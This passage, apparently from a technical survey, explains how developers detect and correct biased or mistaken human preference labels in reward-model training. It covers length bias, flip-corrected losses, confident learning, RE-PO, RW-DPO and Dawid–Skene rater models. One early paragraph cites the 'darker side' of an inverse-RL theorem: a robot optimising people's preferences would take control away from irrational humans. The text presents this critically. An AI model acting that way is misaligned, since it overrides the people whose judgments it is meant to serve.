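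A developer correcting for length could easily mistake a sound preference for a bias. Suppose labelers prefer longer answers about medicines because the longer ones include warnings. A correction based only on accuracy and length, with no feature for warnings, would treat this preference as length bias and train the policy to leave the warnings out.

Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. This protects values that the developer might have overlooked, but it doesn't help with shared biases. If length is one of the features and the human consistently favors it, the robot will infer that the human values length, and it will obey.

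They also propose a way for the robot to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each, whether it would have chosen the same action after seeing that order alone. With the right features it nearly always would, so frequent mismatches suggest that a feature is missing and that the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check reduced the harm from missing features and did no harm when none were missing. The check wouldn't detect a bias toward length either, because some set of weights explains a length-biased order.

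The theorem is only about the value of what the robot does. Armstrong and Mindermann point out its "darker side": a robot that best served people's preferences would take control away from anyone irrational. If the labels have authority, as those from Coyne's representative groups would, a better expected outcome is not enough to justify overruling them.

### How accurate must the model of labelers be?

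No model of labelers will be exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that psychology and machine learning can improve models of human behavior in general but can't make them free of error. So it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred values.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives fairly optimistic results on how errors in a model of human behavior affect the values inferred with it. It proves that a tiny error in the model can, in the worst case, produce a huge error in the inferred values, but the construction requires a person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions in the dataset. It also proves that, under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the values is at most proportional to the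 error in the model.

Hong and colleagues also tested this on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, the error in the inferred goal fell steadily. The test was easy because the goal was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The researchers also assume that only one set of values fits the data best, so they do not address the problem that the length formula illustrates.

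In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) criticize that assumption and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the distance between two sets of values on a scale from 0, when both rank all courses of action in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. If any of the commonly used models of behavior is even slightly wrong about how much people discount future rewards, the error in the values inferred with it is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

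The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Skalse and Abate show that no guarantee exists without further assumptions. Hong and colleagues add such assumptions, show that a guarantee then exists, and find that errors stayed small in the cases they tried. The result about discounting doesn't carry over directly to pairwise labels, because a labeler comparing two finished answers isn't weighing present rewards against future ones.

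In the length formula, an error in the assumed bias causes an equal error in the scores. If the true bias is 0.5 and the developer subtracts 0.3, long answers keep an undeserved bonus of 0.2. At a training strength of 4, even this small bonus raises the share of long answers from 50% to 69%. If the developer subtracts 0.7 instead, the share falls to 31%.

Misjudging how noisy people are does less damage. Milli and colleagues proved that it doesn't change what their simulated robot does, and Skalse and Abate cite similar results for the common models. A wrong noise level multiplies all the values by the same number, so the best action stays the same. It can still do some harm in a reward model, because doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as doubling the training strength.

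### What can settle the question

A developer needs something besides ordinary labels to decide how much of $b$ is bias. It could use trusted labels, an experiment, the labelers' own revised judgments, or an explicit assumption.

Ferrara and colleagues suggest getting the missing number directly from a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased. If these trusted judges favor long answers by 0.1 and ordinary labelers favor them by 0.5, the difference of 0.4 is bias. But a small set may be too imprecise. With 200 comparisons between otherwise equal answers, the margin of error on the trusted judges' preference is about ±0.28. At a strength of 4, an error that large could move the share of long answers from 50% to 75%. With 2,000 comparisons, the margin falls to about ±0.09, and the share could still reach 59%.

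This method assumes that the trusted judges don't share the bias, and ordinary labels can't confirm that. The data in the table above fit equally well whether we assume Ana or Ben is unbiased. The assumption is easiest to defend when the judges can check their answers against a reference, such as a dosing guide, and hardest on matters of style.

Experiments can reveal some biases that observation can't. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed at different rates. An observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but the user mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. The user will behave exactly like someone with accurate perception whose option succeeds 70% of the time. The researchers prove that no analysis of the choices can distinguish the two users, and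 the classifiers they trained did no better than chance.

The result is different for confirmation bias, where people dismiss evidence more readily the more confident they are. If the observer makes an option fail repeatedly, a user with accurate perception soon gives up on it, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, the observer could reliably distinguish the two after 16 rounds when it controlled the user's choices, and after 27 when it had to wait for the user to choose the option. The method depends on the bias varying with the user's beliefs, so it fails for a fixed bias that makes people overlook some successes but never imagine any.

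Biechy and colleagues tested no human users, and they say forcing 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice. They would also prohibit fabricated results and limit such tests to low-stakes settings where people have consented. A steady preference for longer answers resembles the fixed bias more than confirmation bias, so this kind of experiment might not reveal it.

A more direct experiment changes the length of the answers, as Yang and colleagues did with legal documents. This can estimate $b$, the effect of length on the choice. To call that effect a bias, the developer still has to assume that the added text was worthless.

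**Second thoughts** might reveal why labelers chose the long answer. The developer could highlight the repeated passages and ask labelers whether they stand by their choice. If most of them switch, they probably mistook length for content. This is also an experiment, but it doesn't deceive the labelers, and it lets them decide whether they made a mistake. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. The smoker's regret is evidence about their values that their purchases don't provide.

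Asking people to reconsider assumes that their later judgment is better, which Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to doubt. In one experiment they cite, people sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after the researchers argued for one side. In another, the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. People are also partly blind to their own biases. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels don't reflect any preference, in which case asking people to reconsider may create one.

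A developer can check for some of this by giving different labelers different explanations, including one that defends the longer answer. If labelers reach the same verdict either way, their second thoughts deserve considerable weight. If they simply agree with the explanation they were given, the developer has mostly measured how persuasive its explanations are. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to a stable verdict, since what people say on reflection is also behavior. The developer has to assume that what labelers say on reflection reveals their values better than a quick click does, an assumption many people would accept.

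**A stated assumption** is the option that takes the least work, and the other three depend on one anyway. The developer might state that any preference for the longer of two answers with the same information is an error. Ferrara and colleagues propose a method that by default relies on a different assumption, that the trained policy should produce long answers about as often as the starting policy did. They tested the method on 30,847 judgments by 227 real labelers. Ordinary training made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer, and the correction removed about half of that increase.

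Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that the token count can't show whether the correction stopped in the right place, since a longer answer is sometimes better. Keeping the starting policy's habits preserves any bias in them. The developer can set a target instead, but Ferrara and colleagues call the choice between these options a "normative decision" because the labels don't determine which to choose.

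An explicit assumption can still be wrong. Suppose a developer writes down that repetition has no value. Repetition only delays someone who is boiling an egg, but it may help someone who is learning a difficult idea. Because the assumption is written down, a teacher can object to it, and the developer can limit the rule to quick factual questions. Who is entitled to make that decision depends on what the labels stand for.

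## Correct isolated wrong labels

Some wrong labels are slips that don't reflect what the labeler values. The tired labeler who clicked on Sydney would agree that the capital is Canberra. If such slips are rare and scattered, a developer can correct for them by assuming only that most labels on similar pairs are right. Several methods do this without any record of who gave which label. They range from making the reward model less certain of every label to reversing particular labels.

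### Soft labels

Ordinary training treats each label as certain. If a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, so a flexible enough reward model can become very confident about a slip. A soft label gives the chosen answer a probability of, say, 90% instead of 100%. Write $d$ for the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and $\varepsilon$ for the share of labels that the developer thinks are wrong. There are two possible losses on a pair, depending on whether the recorded label or its reverse is correct:

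$$L_{\text{recorded}} = -\log \sigma(d), \qquad L_{\text{reversed}} = -\log \sigma(-d)$$

Soft labels mix them:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{recorded}} + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{reversed}}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the loss on a single pair is lowest at a gap of 2.2, where the model gives the chosen answer a 90% chance. If the gap grows beyond that, training narrows it.

Soft labels limit the effect of an accidental wrong label, but they don't correct it. Suppose every attentive labeler would choose Canberra, but 10% of labelers click on the wrong answer, so 90% of the labels favor Canberra. Soft labels lower the reward model's prediction to 82%, further from the 100% that attentive labelers would have given. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) criticize soft labels for this distortion and propose a loss that moves the prediction toward 100%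 instead.

### A loss corrected for a known flip rate

Chowdhury's loss subtracts the reversed term instead of adding it:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{recorded}} - \varepsilon\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose random slips reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels. Let $L_{\text{right}}$ be the loss on a pair with its correct label and $L_{\text{wrong}}$ the loss with the opposite label. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the recorded label is correct, and with probability $\varepsilon$ the two losses swap places. The average of the numerator is therefore

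$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_{\text{right}} - \varepsilon L_{\text{wrong}}\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_{\text{wrong}} - \varepsilon L_{\text{right}}\big]$$

The $L_{\text{wrong}}$ terms cancel, which leaves $(1-2\varepsilon)L_{\text{right}}$. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives $L_{\text{right}}$, the loss that clean labels would have produced. In the Canberra example, the corrected prediction is 100%.

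This holds only on average. On a single pair, the corrected loss pushes toward the recorded answer harder than the ordinary loss does, and the effects of wrong labels cancel only across many similar pairs. The correction also makes training less precise. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that is proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. A flip rate $\varepsilon$ of 20% requires about 2.8 times as many labels for the same guarantee, and a rate of 40% requires 25 times as many.

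The developer also has to know $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury and colleagues assume it is known in proving their theoretical results, and suggest tuning it on held-out data in practice. Asking labelers to judge the same pairs again gives a rough estimate, but misses any mistake they make both times.

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested both losses on 3-billion-parameter reward models after randomly flipping some of the training labels. The table gives the average accuracy over several test sets.

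| Training labels flipped | Ordinary loss | Soft labels | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.4% | 72.6% | 74.1% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 69.9% | 70.0% |
| 40% | 63.4% | 61.9% | 62.3% |

Both methods helped when a fifth of the labels were wrong, and both did slightly worse than ordinary training when two-fifths were.

Neither method can make the reward model score an answer higher when most labelers chose the other one. If a share $p$ of labelers choose an answer and the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is below 50%, the corrected loss leads to a prediction of $\frac{p-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which is above one half exactly when $p$ is. Soft labels also leave the majority's answer ahead.

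### Confident learning

Both losses apply the same correction to every label. Confident learning instead looks for the particular labels that are probably wrong. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed it for data in which each item belongs to a class, such as photographs of animals. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into four parts. Train a classifier on three of them and use it to predict the labels in the fourth, then rotate, so that no prediction comes from a classifier that has already seen the label in question.
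2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives that class among items with that label.
3. Compare each item's predicted probabilities with the thresholds. If one class reaches its threshold, count that class as the item's likely label. If several do, take the most probable, and if none does, leave the item out.
4. Make a table of given labels against likely labels. Items whose two labels differ are the suspects.
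5. Remove the suspects, give the remaining items in each class more weight to make up for the loss, and train the final model.

Suppose a photograph has the label "fox", and the classifier gives it a 20% chance of being a fox and a 90% chance of being a dog. (In this example from the paper, the probabilities needn't add up to 100%.) If the thresholds are 60% for foxes and 80% for dogs, the photograph counts as a dog mislabeled as a fox. Separate thresholds matter because a classifier may be more confident about some classes than others.

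A developer could change suspect labels instead of removing them. Northcutt and colleagues prefer removal, partly because repeated relabeling can fail to converge. Relabeling also adds an error whenever it reverses a correct label, while removing a wrong label loses a little information.

### Choose classes that can reveal a bias

Pairwise labels have no natural classes. Many datasets list the chosen answer before the rejected one, so every pair has the same label. The developer could shuffle the answers and use the classes "first answer preferred" and "second answer preferred", but then a bias toward longer answers would produce equal numbers of errors in both directions.

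Take the earlier example of labelers who are wrong on 10% of pairs where the longer answer is better and 30% where the shorter one is, with 500 pairs of each kind. With shuffled answers, the table would show about 100 errors each way, just as if labelers slipped at random on 20% of all pairs. If the classes are "longer answer preferred" and "shorter answer preferred", a perfect classifier would give this table:

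| Correct label | Labelers preferred the longer answer | Labelers preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better | 450 | 50 |
| Shorter answer is better | 150 | 350 |

Labelers wrongly chose the longer answer three times as often as they wrongly chose the shorter one. To find a bias toward flattery, the developer would need different classes, such as "more agreeable answer preferred". The method, like a regression on named features, can reveal only biases somebody thought to look for.

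The classes also matter because confident learning assumes that the chance of an error depends only on an item's correct class. A leopard is more likely to be mislabeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but the method treats all leopards as equally likely to get the label "jaguar". This assumption is crude for pairwise labels, since some comparisons are much harder than others.

### Are the suspect labels really wrong?

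Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, the open-source version of confident learning, on five preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in Peking University's dataset, 39.0% in Anthropic's and 47.8% in SHP, another human-labeled dataset.

It is hard to believe that nearly half the labels in a dataset are wrong. A classifier that had learned nothing would also disagree with about half of them, so a high figure may mean only that the classifier can't predict what labelers prefer. Pan and colleagues also model answers one at a time instead of in pairs, so a good answer that lost to an even better one could look like a labeling error.

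Even with images, where the correct answer is usually clear, a flagged label isn't always a mistake. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet, a large image collection, are labeled "projectile", which is imprecise but true. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the errors confident learning flagged did not match those people recognized.

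### Flipping

Flipping is the most drastic correction, because the developer trains the reward model on the opposite of what the labeler said. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran an early test with chatbot answers in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dataset, each with the data in a different order. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the difference across the models. The average was negative on about 25% of the pairs, which means that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on the label.

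The researchers then used GPT-4 to label the validation set, which none of the ten models had trained on. They sorted the pairs by average gap and compared GPT-4's labels with the original ones.

| Validation pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the original label |
|---|---|
| 500 with the lowest gaps | 16.4% |
| Pairs with gaps near zero | 54.4% |
| 500 with the highest gaps | 95.6% |

If GPT-4 is right, flipping the 500 labels with the lowest gaps would make 83.6% of them correct. But flipping labels with gaps near zero wouldn't help. In one such pair, neither reply to someone who wants a running routine is clearly better: "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

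Wang and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and flipping the labels in their training data improved them. This shows that the labels in the bottom 20% conflict with the rest of the dataset. The same conflict would appear if most labelers shared a bias and these labels came from the few who didn't.

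GPT-4's agreement with the ten models is better evidence because GPT-4 hadn't trained on these labels, though it could still share a bias with the labelers. When Wang and colleagues trained on the full dataset, ordinary reward models predicted the original validation labels better than models trained with flipped labels. The models trained with flipped labels gave steadier results on GPT-4's labels. They concluded that the ordinary models had learned the labelers' errors. Flipping could also have produced these results by replacing some of the labelers' preferences with ones that GPT-4 happens to share.

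Policies trained with the corrected reward models gave more harmless answers, as rated by GPT-4-turbo, but the gain in helpfulness was smaller. Wang and colleagues recommend flipping labels only if the developer can accurately identify the wrong ones.

### RE-PO: estimate whether each label is right

Flipping is all or nothing, although the evidence against a label can be weak or strong. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability that each label is right and train on it accordingly. Suppose the current model gives the recorded choice a probability of $p$, and a share $\eta$ of all labels are reliable. The probability that this label is right is then

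$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Say 90% of labels are reliable. If the model gives the chosen answer a 20% chance, $w$ is 0.69, so the label is more likely right than wrong. If the model gives it a 5% chance, $w$ falls to 0.32. Training then uses a soft label with probability $w$ on the chosen answer and $1-w$ on the rejected one. When $w$ is below one half, this pushes the model mostly toward the rejected answer. RE-PO then updates $\eta$ to the average of the $w$ values and repeats the process with the improved model.

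Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to four methods that train a policy directly on labels, including direct preference optimization (DPO). They measured how often an AI judge preferred the policy's answers to a reference model's, adjusting for length. This win rate rose in all eight combinations of method and model, by 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points. The largest gain was from 28.5% to 35.5%, for DPO with the open model Mistral-7B.

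The size of that gain depended on the settings. Changing the starting value of $\eta$, or how quickly RE-PO updates it, gave win rates between 30.1% and 33.4%, all better than ordinary DPO. The loss that corrects for a single flip rate did slightly worse than ordinary DPO on Mistral-7B and 3.5 points worse on Llama-3-8B.

The main datasets didn't identify the labelers, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one person. When labelers are identified, RE-PO can estimate each one's reliability separately. The researchers warn that if the starting model is badly misaligned, it could assign high confidence to wrong labels, and RE-PO might then fail to correct them.

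### RW-DPO: leave most labels alone

RE-PO discounts nearly every label a little. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, designed a method called RW-DPO that changes only the labels the model clearly contradicts. It gives each label a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and sets the probability of the recorded choice to

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

A label with a weight of 1 counts in full. Training ignores a label with a weight of 0.5 and reverses one with a weight of 0. RW-DPO starts from a policy trained in the ordinary way, then alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy. A penalty for lowering a weight keeps it at exactly 1 if the model agrees with the label or only mildly disagrees. The penalty eventually stops growing, so the weight can fall to 0 if the model disagrees strongly enough.

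Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons after randomly flipping up to 30% of the labels. A separate reward model compared the trained model's answers with those of a policy trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the two were equally good. They gave the soft-label and corrected-loss methods the true flip rate. They also included *PLC-DPO* (2026), which estimates whether each label is right, reversed or a tie.

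| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Soft labels | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Corrected loss | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO's results didn't fall as the flip rate rose, even though it flagged only 30–31% of the flipped labels. It also flagged 11–13% of the others, so at least half of its flags fell on labels that nobody had flipped. With the settings in this experiment, it reduced the weight of suspect labels but never reversed them.

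PLC-DPO did about as well even though its corrections were no more likely to fall on flipped labels than on others. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped. A better win rate therefore doesn't show that a method can tell which labels are wrong, since part of the advantage must come from something else, perhaps from making the policy less confident in general.

### What one label per pair can reveal

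Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method could do with one label per pair. Imagine a developer who knows the true scores of both answers and has to decide whether a particular label is flipped. If flips are as common as correct labels, the developer will be wrong at least this often:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

Here $d$ is the true gap between the scores. The formula equals the share of careful labelers who would choose the less popular answer. If careful labelers split 70–30, even the best method errs 30% of the time, because a label for the less popular answer could be a slip or a careful labeler's choice.

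Slips are usually rarer than that, which makes flipping labels even harder to justify on such pairs. Suppose random slips reverse 10% of labels, and careful labelers would choose A 70% of the time. About 34% of the recorded labels then favor B, and only about a fifth of those are slips. Flipping them all would correct about one label for every four it made wrong.

To find every flipped label in a dataset of size $n$, the gaps would have to be about $\log n$, which grows with the dataset because there are more labels to get right. For 20,000 labels, that is a gap of 9.9, where only one careful labeler in 20,000 would choose the worse answer. Many pairs of chatbot answers are much less clear-cut. Collecting several labels on each pair would help. Luo and colleagues note that estimating a partly reliable label's exact weight requires either repeated labels or further assumptions.

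The method can work very well on clear-cut pairs. In simulations where labels were flipped only on pairs with a true gap of at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the rest.

### When the errors lean one way

All of these methods can fail when labelers share a bias. Suppose the shorter answer is better on a quarter of the pairs, but labelers like length and 60% of their labels there are wrong. On the other pairs the longer answer is better, and only 5% of the labels are wrong. The overall error rate is

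$$0.25 \times 60\% + 0.75 \times 5\% = 18.75\%$$

A developer who measured this rate and corrected every label for it would get the following results on the biased quarter. The last column applies when half of the starting policy's answers are long and the training strength is 4.

| Training on the biased quarter | Predicted share preferring the better, shorter answer | Lead of the longer answer's score | Long answers after training |
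|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 40% | 0.41 | 84% |
| Soft labels, $\varepsilon$ = 18.75% | 44% | 0.25 | 73% |
| Corrected loss, $\varepsilon$ = 18.75% | 34% | 0.66 | 93% |

The reward model learns the wrong preference in every row. The corrected loss makes the error worse because it treats the 40% of labels that are right as partly the result of slips. On the other pairs, it raises the share preferring the better answer from 95% to an impossible 122%, so training would keep widening the gap between the two answers' scores.

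Flipping labels does more damage. Suppose the developer trains a reward model on these labels and flips every label that differs from the model's prediction. This corrects all the errors (3.75% of the dataset) on the pairs without the bias, but it also reverses the correct labels (10% of the dataset) on the biased quarter. The share of wrong labels rises from 18.75% to 25%, and a later check for contradictions would find none because the labels are now consistent with one another.

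RE-PO starts out with the same problem. If it initially assumes that 90% of labels are reliable, and its model has learned the labelers' 60–40 split, it gives each wrong label on the biased quarter a 93% chance of being right and each correct label an 86% chance. Zhang, Jing and colleagues use a second reward model to choose the training pairs, which can stop one model from reinforcing its own random mistakes. In their tests with 40% of labels flipped at random, this raised average accuracy from 63.4% to 68.2%. But two models trained on the same biased labels will tend to learn the same bias.

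Confident learning can do better in this example if its classes are well chosen. Suppose its classifier predicts the labelers' choices exactly. With the classes "longer preferred" and "shorter preferred", the thresholds are 89% and 30%. On the biased quarter, the classifier gives "longer preferred" 60%, below its threshold, and "shorter preferred" 40%, above its threshold. Confident learning therefore flags all the wrong labels, even though most labels in that quarter are wrong. With the classes "first preferred" and "second preferred", both thresholds are 81%. No pair in the biased quarter reaches either one, so every error there stays in the data.

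This success depends on the assumption that errors are equally likely on all pairs in the same class. Labelers choose the longer answer 95% of the time on most pairs and 60% of the time on the biased quarter, and the method attributes the whole difference to the shorter answer being better there. If these were instead close calls on which 60% of people really preferred the longer answer, the labels, predictions and flags would be identical, and confident learning would overrule a correct majority.

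### Tests with random flips

Most published tests provide little evidence about this problem because they create wrong labels by flipping some at random. Chowdhury, Zhang, Luo, Cao and Pan, each with colleagues, all did this in their experiments with language models. Researchers then know exactly which labels they changed, but the errors are unrelated to length, flattery or anything else about the answers. A method can therefore pass such a test without being able to correct any bias that labelers share. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which discards labels that clash with those on similar answers, may fail when errors are systematic.

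Luo and colleagues also simulated flips that depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, as they would if labelers were biased toward length. They measured error as the angle between the estimated and true preferences, which reflects whether the model gives each feature the right relative importance. The average error was 0.591 with the ordinary loss, 0.592 with the corrected loss and 0.566 with RW-DPO, compared with 0.153 when training used the correct labels. RW-DPO was the best of the methods they tried, but it removed only about 6% of the error the flips had caused. Luo and colleagues explain that such flips can point the initial model in the wrong direction, and that RW-DPO then stays close to where it started.

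Another method, FA-DPO, lets the flip rate depend on features of the pair. It could in principle use a rate of 60% on the biased quarter and 5% elsewhere, and the corrected loss would then recover the right preference in both groups. But its guarantee holds only if its model of the flips is correct, and a developer can't confirm that from the labels. Before using any of these methods, a developer should therefore check the method's results against trusted labels on pairs where the shorter answer may be better.

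## Model each labeler's reliability and leanings

The methods for correcting isolated mistakes mostly ignore who gave each label. A developer who records this can give less weight to labelers who are often wrong and correct for a labeler who favors long answers. This requires a rater model, a statistical description of how a particular labeler's answers differ from the correct ones. The developer usually has to fit this model without knowing the correct answers.

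### The Dawid–Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on patient records, which can contain errors even when nobody knows the patient's true answer. Their method alternates between guessing the truth and grading the people who recorded it. With pairwise labels, it works as follows:

1. Guess the better answer in each pair, for example by majority vote.
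2. Treat the guesses as true and make an error table for each labeler. The table gives the share of the time the labeler chooses A when A is better, and the share when B is better.
3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability that A is better in each pair.
4. Make new error tables from these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 multiplies the probabilities of the votes:

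$$P(\text{A is better} \mid \text{votes}) \propto P(\text{A is better}) \times \prod_j P(\text{vote of labeler } j \mid \text{A is better})$$

Suppose Clara is right 90% of the time, and Dev and Erin are each right 60% of the time. On one pair, Clara chooses A and the other two choose B. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the votes, the probability that A is better is now 0.144/0.180 = 0.8, even though most of the labelers chose B. It would take six labelers like Dev to outvote Clara.

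The method can work out that Clara is better from how often the labelers agree. Assume that each labeler is equally likely to err in either direction. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, their rate of agreement $a_{12}$ satisfies

$$2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

Clara agrees with Dev and with Erin on 58% of pairs, while Dev and Erin agree with each other on only 52%. Three labelers give three such equations, which we can solve for Clara's accuracy:

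$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1} = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

So $2p_1 - 1$ is 0.8 and Clara's accuracy is 90%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) states the general result that votes alone are enough to estimate the error tables if at least three labelers are informative and their errors are independent.

The square root could also be −0.8, because the votes would look the same if all three labelers were usually wrong, so the developer has to assume they are usually right. The calculation needs a lot of data when labelers are weak. With 200 shared pairs, the margin of error on Dev and Erin's 52% is about 7 percentage points, so we couldn't tell their agreement from chance.

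### When labelers share a liking for length

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model is that labelers' responses are independent given the true label. Under this assumption, once we know which answer is better, learning that Dev chose wrongly doesn't help us predict whether Erin did too. The assumption fails when labelers share a bias.

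Suppose Dev and Erin each choose the longer answer 90% of the time, whatever its quality, and the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs. They are then right 58% of the time. Clara ignores length and is still right 90% of the time. Dev and Erin now agree with each other on 82% of pairs and with Clara on only 56%. If the developer shuffles the answers and records each vote as "first" or "second", the method gives these results:

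| Labeler | Actual accuracy | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | 90% | 58% |
| Dev | 58% | 90% |
| Erin | 58% | 90% |

The estimates are backward because the votes are independent once we know which answer is longer, so the model can fit them perfectly by treating the longer answer as the better one. When Dev and Erin choose the longer answer and Clara chooses the shorter one, the method gives the longer answer a 98% chance of being better, but the actual chance is 14%. More pairs would only make the wrong estimates more precise, and votes from more labelers like Dev would fit the same pattern.

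Adding a second careful labeler would reveal the problem, because the two careful labelers would agree on 82% of pairs, more than the 51% that length alone predicts. Recording votes as "longer" or "shorter" would also stop the method from treating length as truth, since Dev and Erin would choose "longer" equally often on every kind of pair. But that would leave no other informative labeler to compare Clara with.

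Medical researchers face the same problem when they use this kind of model to compare diagnostic tests. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes that the model generally overestimates the tests' accuracy when their results are positively correlated. With more than three tests, researchers can add correlations to the model and check whether it fits better. In the example with Clara, this check would find nothing wrong, even with ten more labelers like Dev.

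Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect of correlated errors with AI judges. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of three language-understanding datasets, and the majority verdict of 100 people served as the truth. On the main dataset, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth

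$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if they had erred independently. Dawid–Skene and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of this gap on any dataset, even with access to the correct answers. By the same measure, human labelers provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, so their errors seem less correlated. But the human majority also defined the truth, so a bias that most people share would not count as an error.

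Knowing every labeler's accuracy does not solve the problem either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case with three judges in which a method that assumes independence is given each judge's true accuracy and still picks the wrong answer with near certainty. The paper's own method also estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, and it did better than the standard methods on three tasks with six AI judges. It couldn't reliably help Clara, though, because the method can explain the votes in her case by treating length as the truth, which leaves no correlation for it to detect.

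*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tests a simpler way to choose which AI-judged pairs to keep. It ranks each pair by how many judges in the majority are outside a cluster with an identified weakness. A developer who knew that Dev and Erin favored length could similarly leave them out when counting each verdict's supporters, but would not have learned of that preference from the votes.

### Reliability scores for real labelers

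*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied Dawid–Skene to chatbot answers in a method called RGPO. Labelers can choose A, B or a tie, so each error table has three rows and three columns. A labeler's reliability is the average of how often they choose correctly when the true label is A, B or a tie. RGPO discards pairs that it classifies as ties and gives the others more weight when reliable labelers agree about them.

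The main test used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 real labelers judged 10,461 pairs, with four labelers per pair. Reliability averaged 0.646, and most labelers scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Random clicking would score 0.33. The lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labeled very few pairs, so those scores are poor evidence of carelessness.

Cao and colleagues ran RE-PO on the same 227 people and found that most had reliability scores close to 1, with a tail of much lower scores. RE-PO compares labels with the predictions of the model it is training, while RGPO compares labelers with one another and includes ties. The two methods' scores therefore aren't comparable, and a score of 0.65 doesn't mean that someone is wrong on 35% of pairs.

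When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B with ordinary DPO, an AI judge preferred its answers to those of a GPT-4 model 35.6% of the time, after adjusting for length. RGPO raised this to 38.3%. Without the reliability estimates, RGPO reached 35.8%, so the estimates seem to account for most of the gain.

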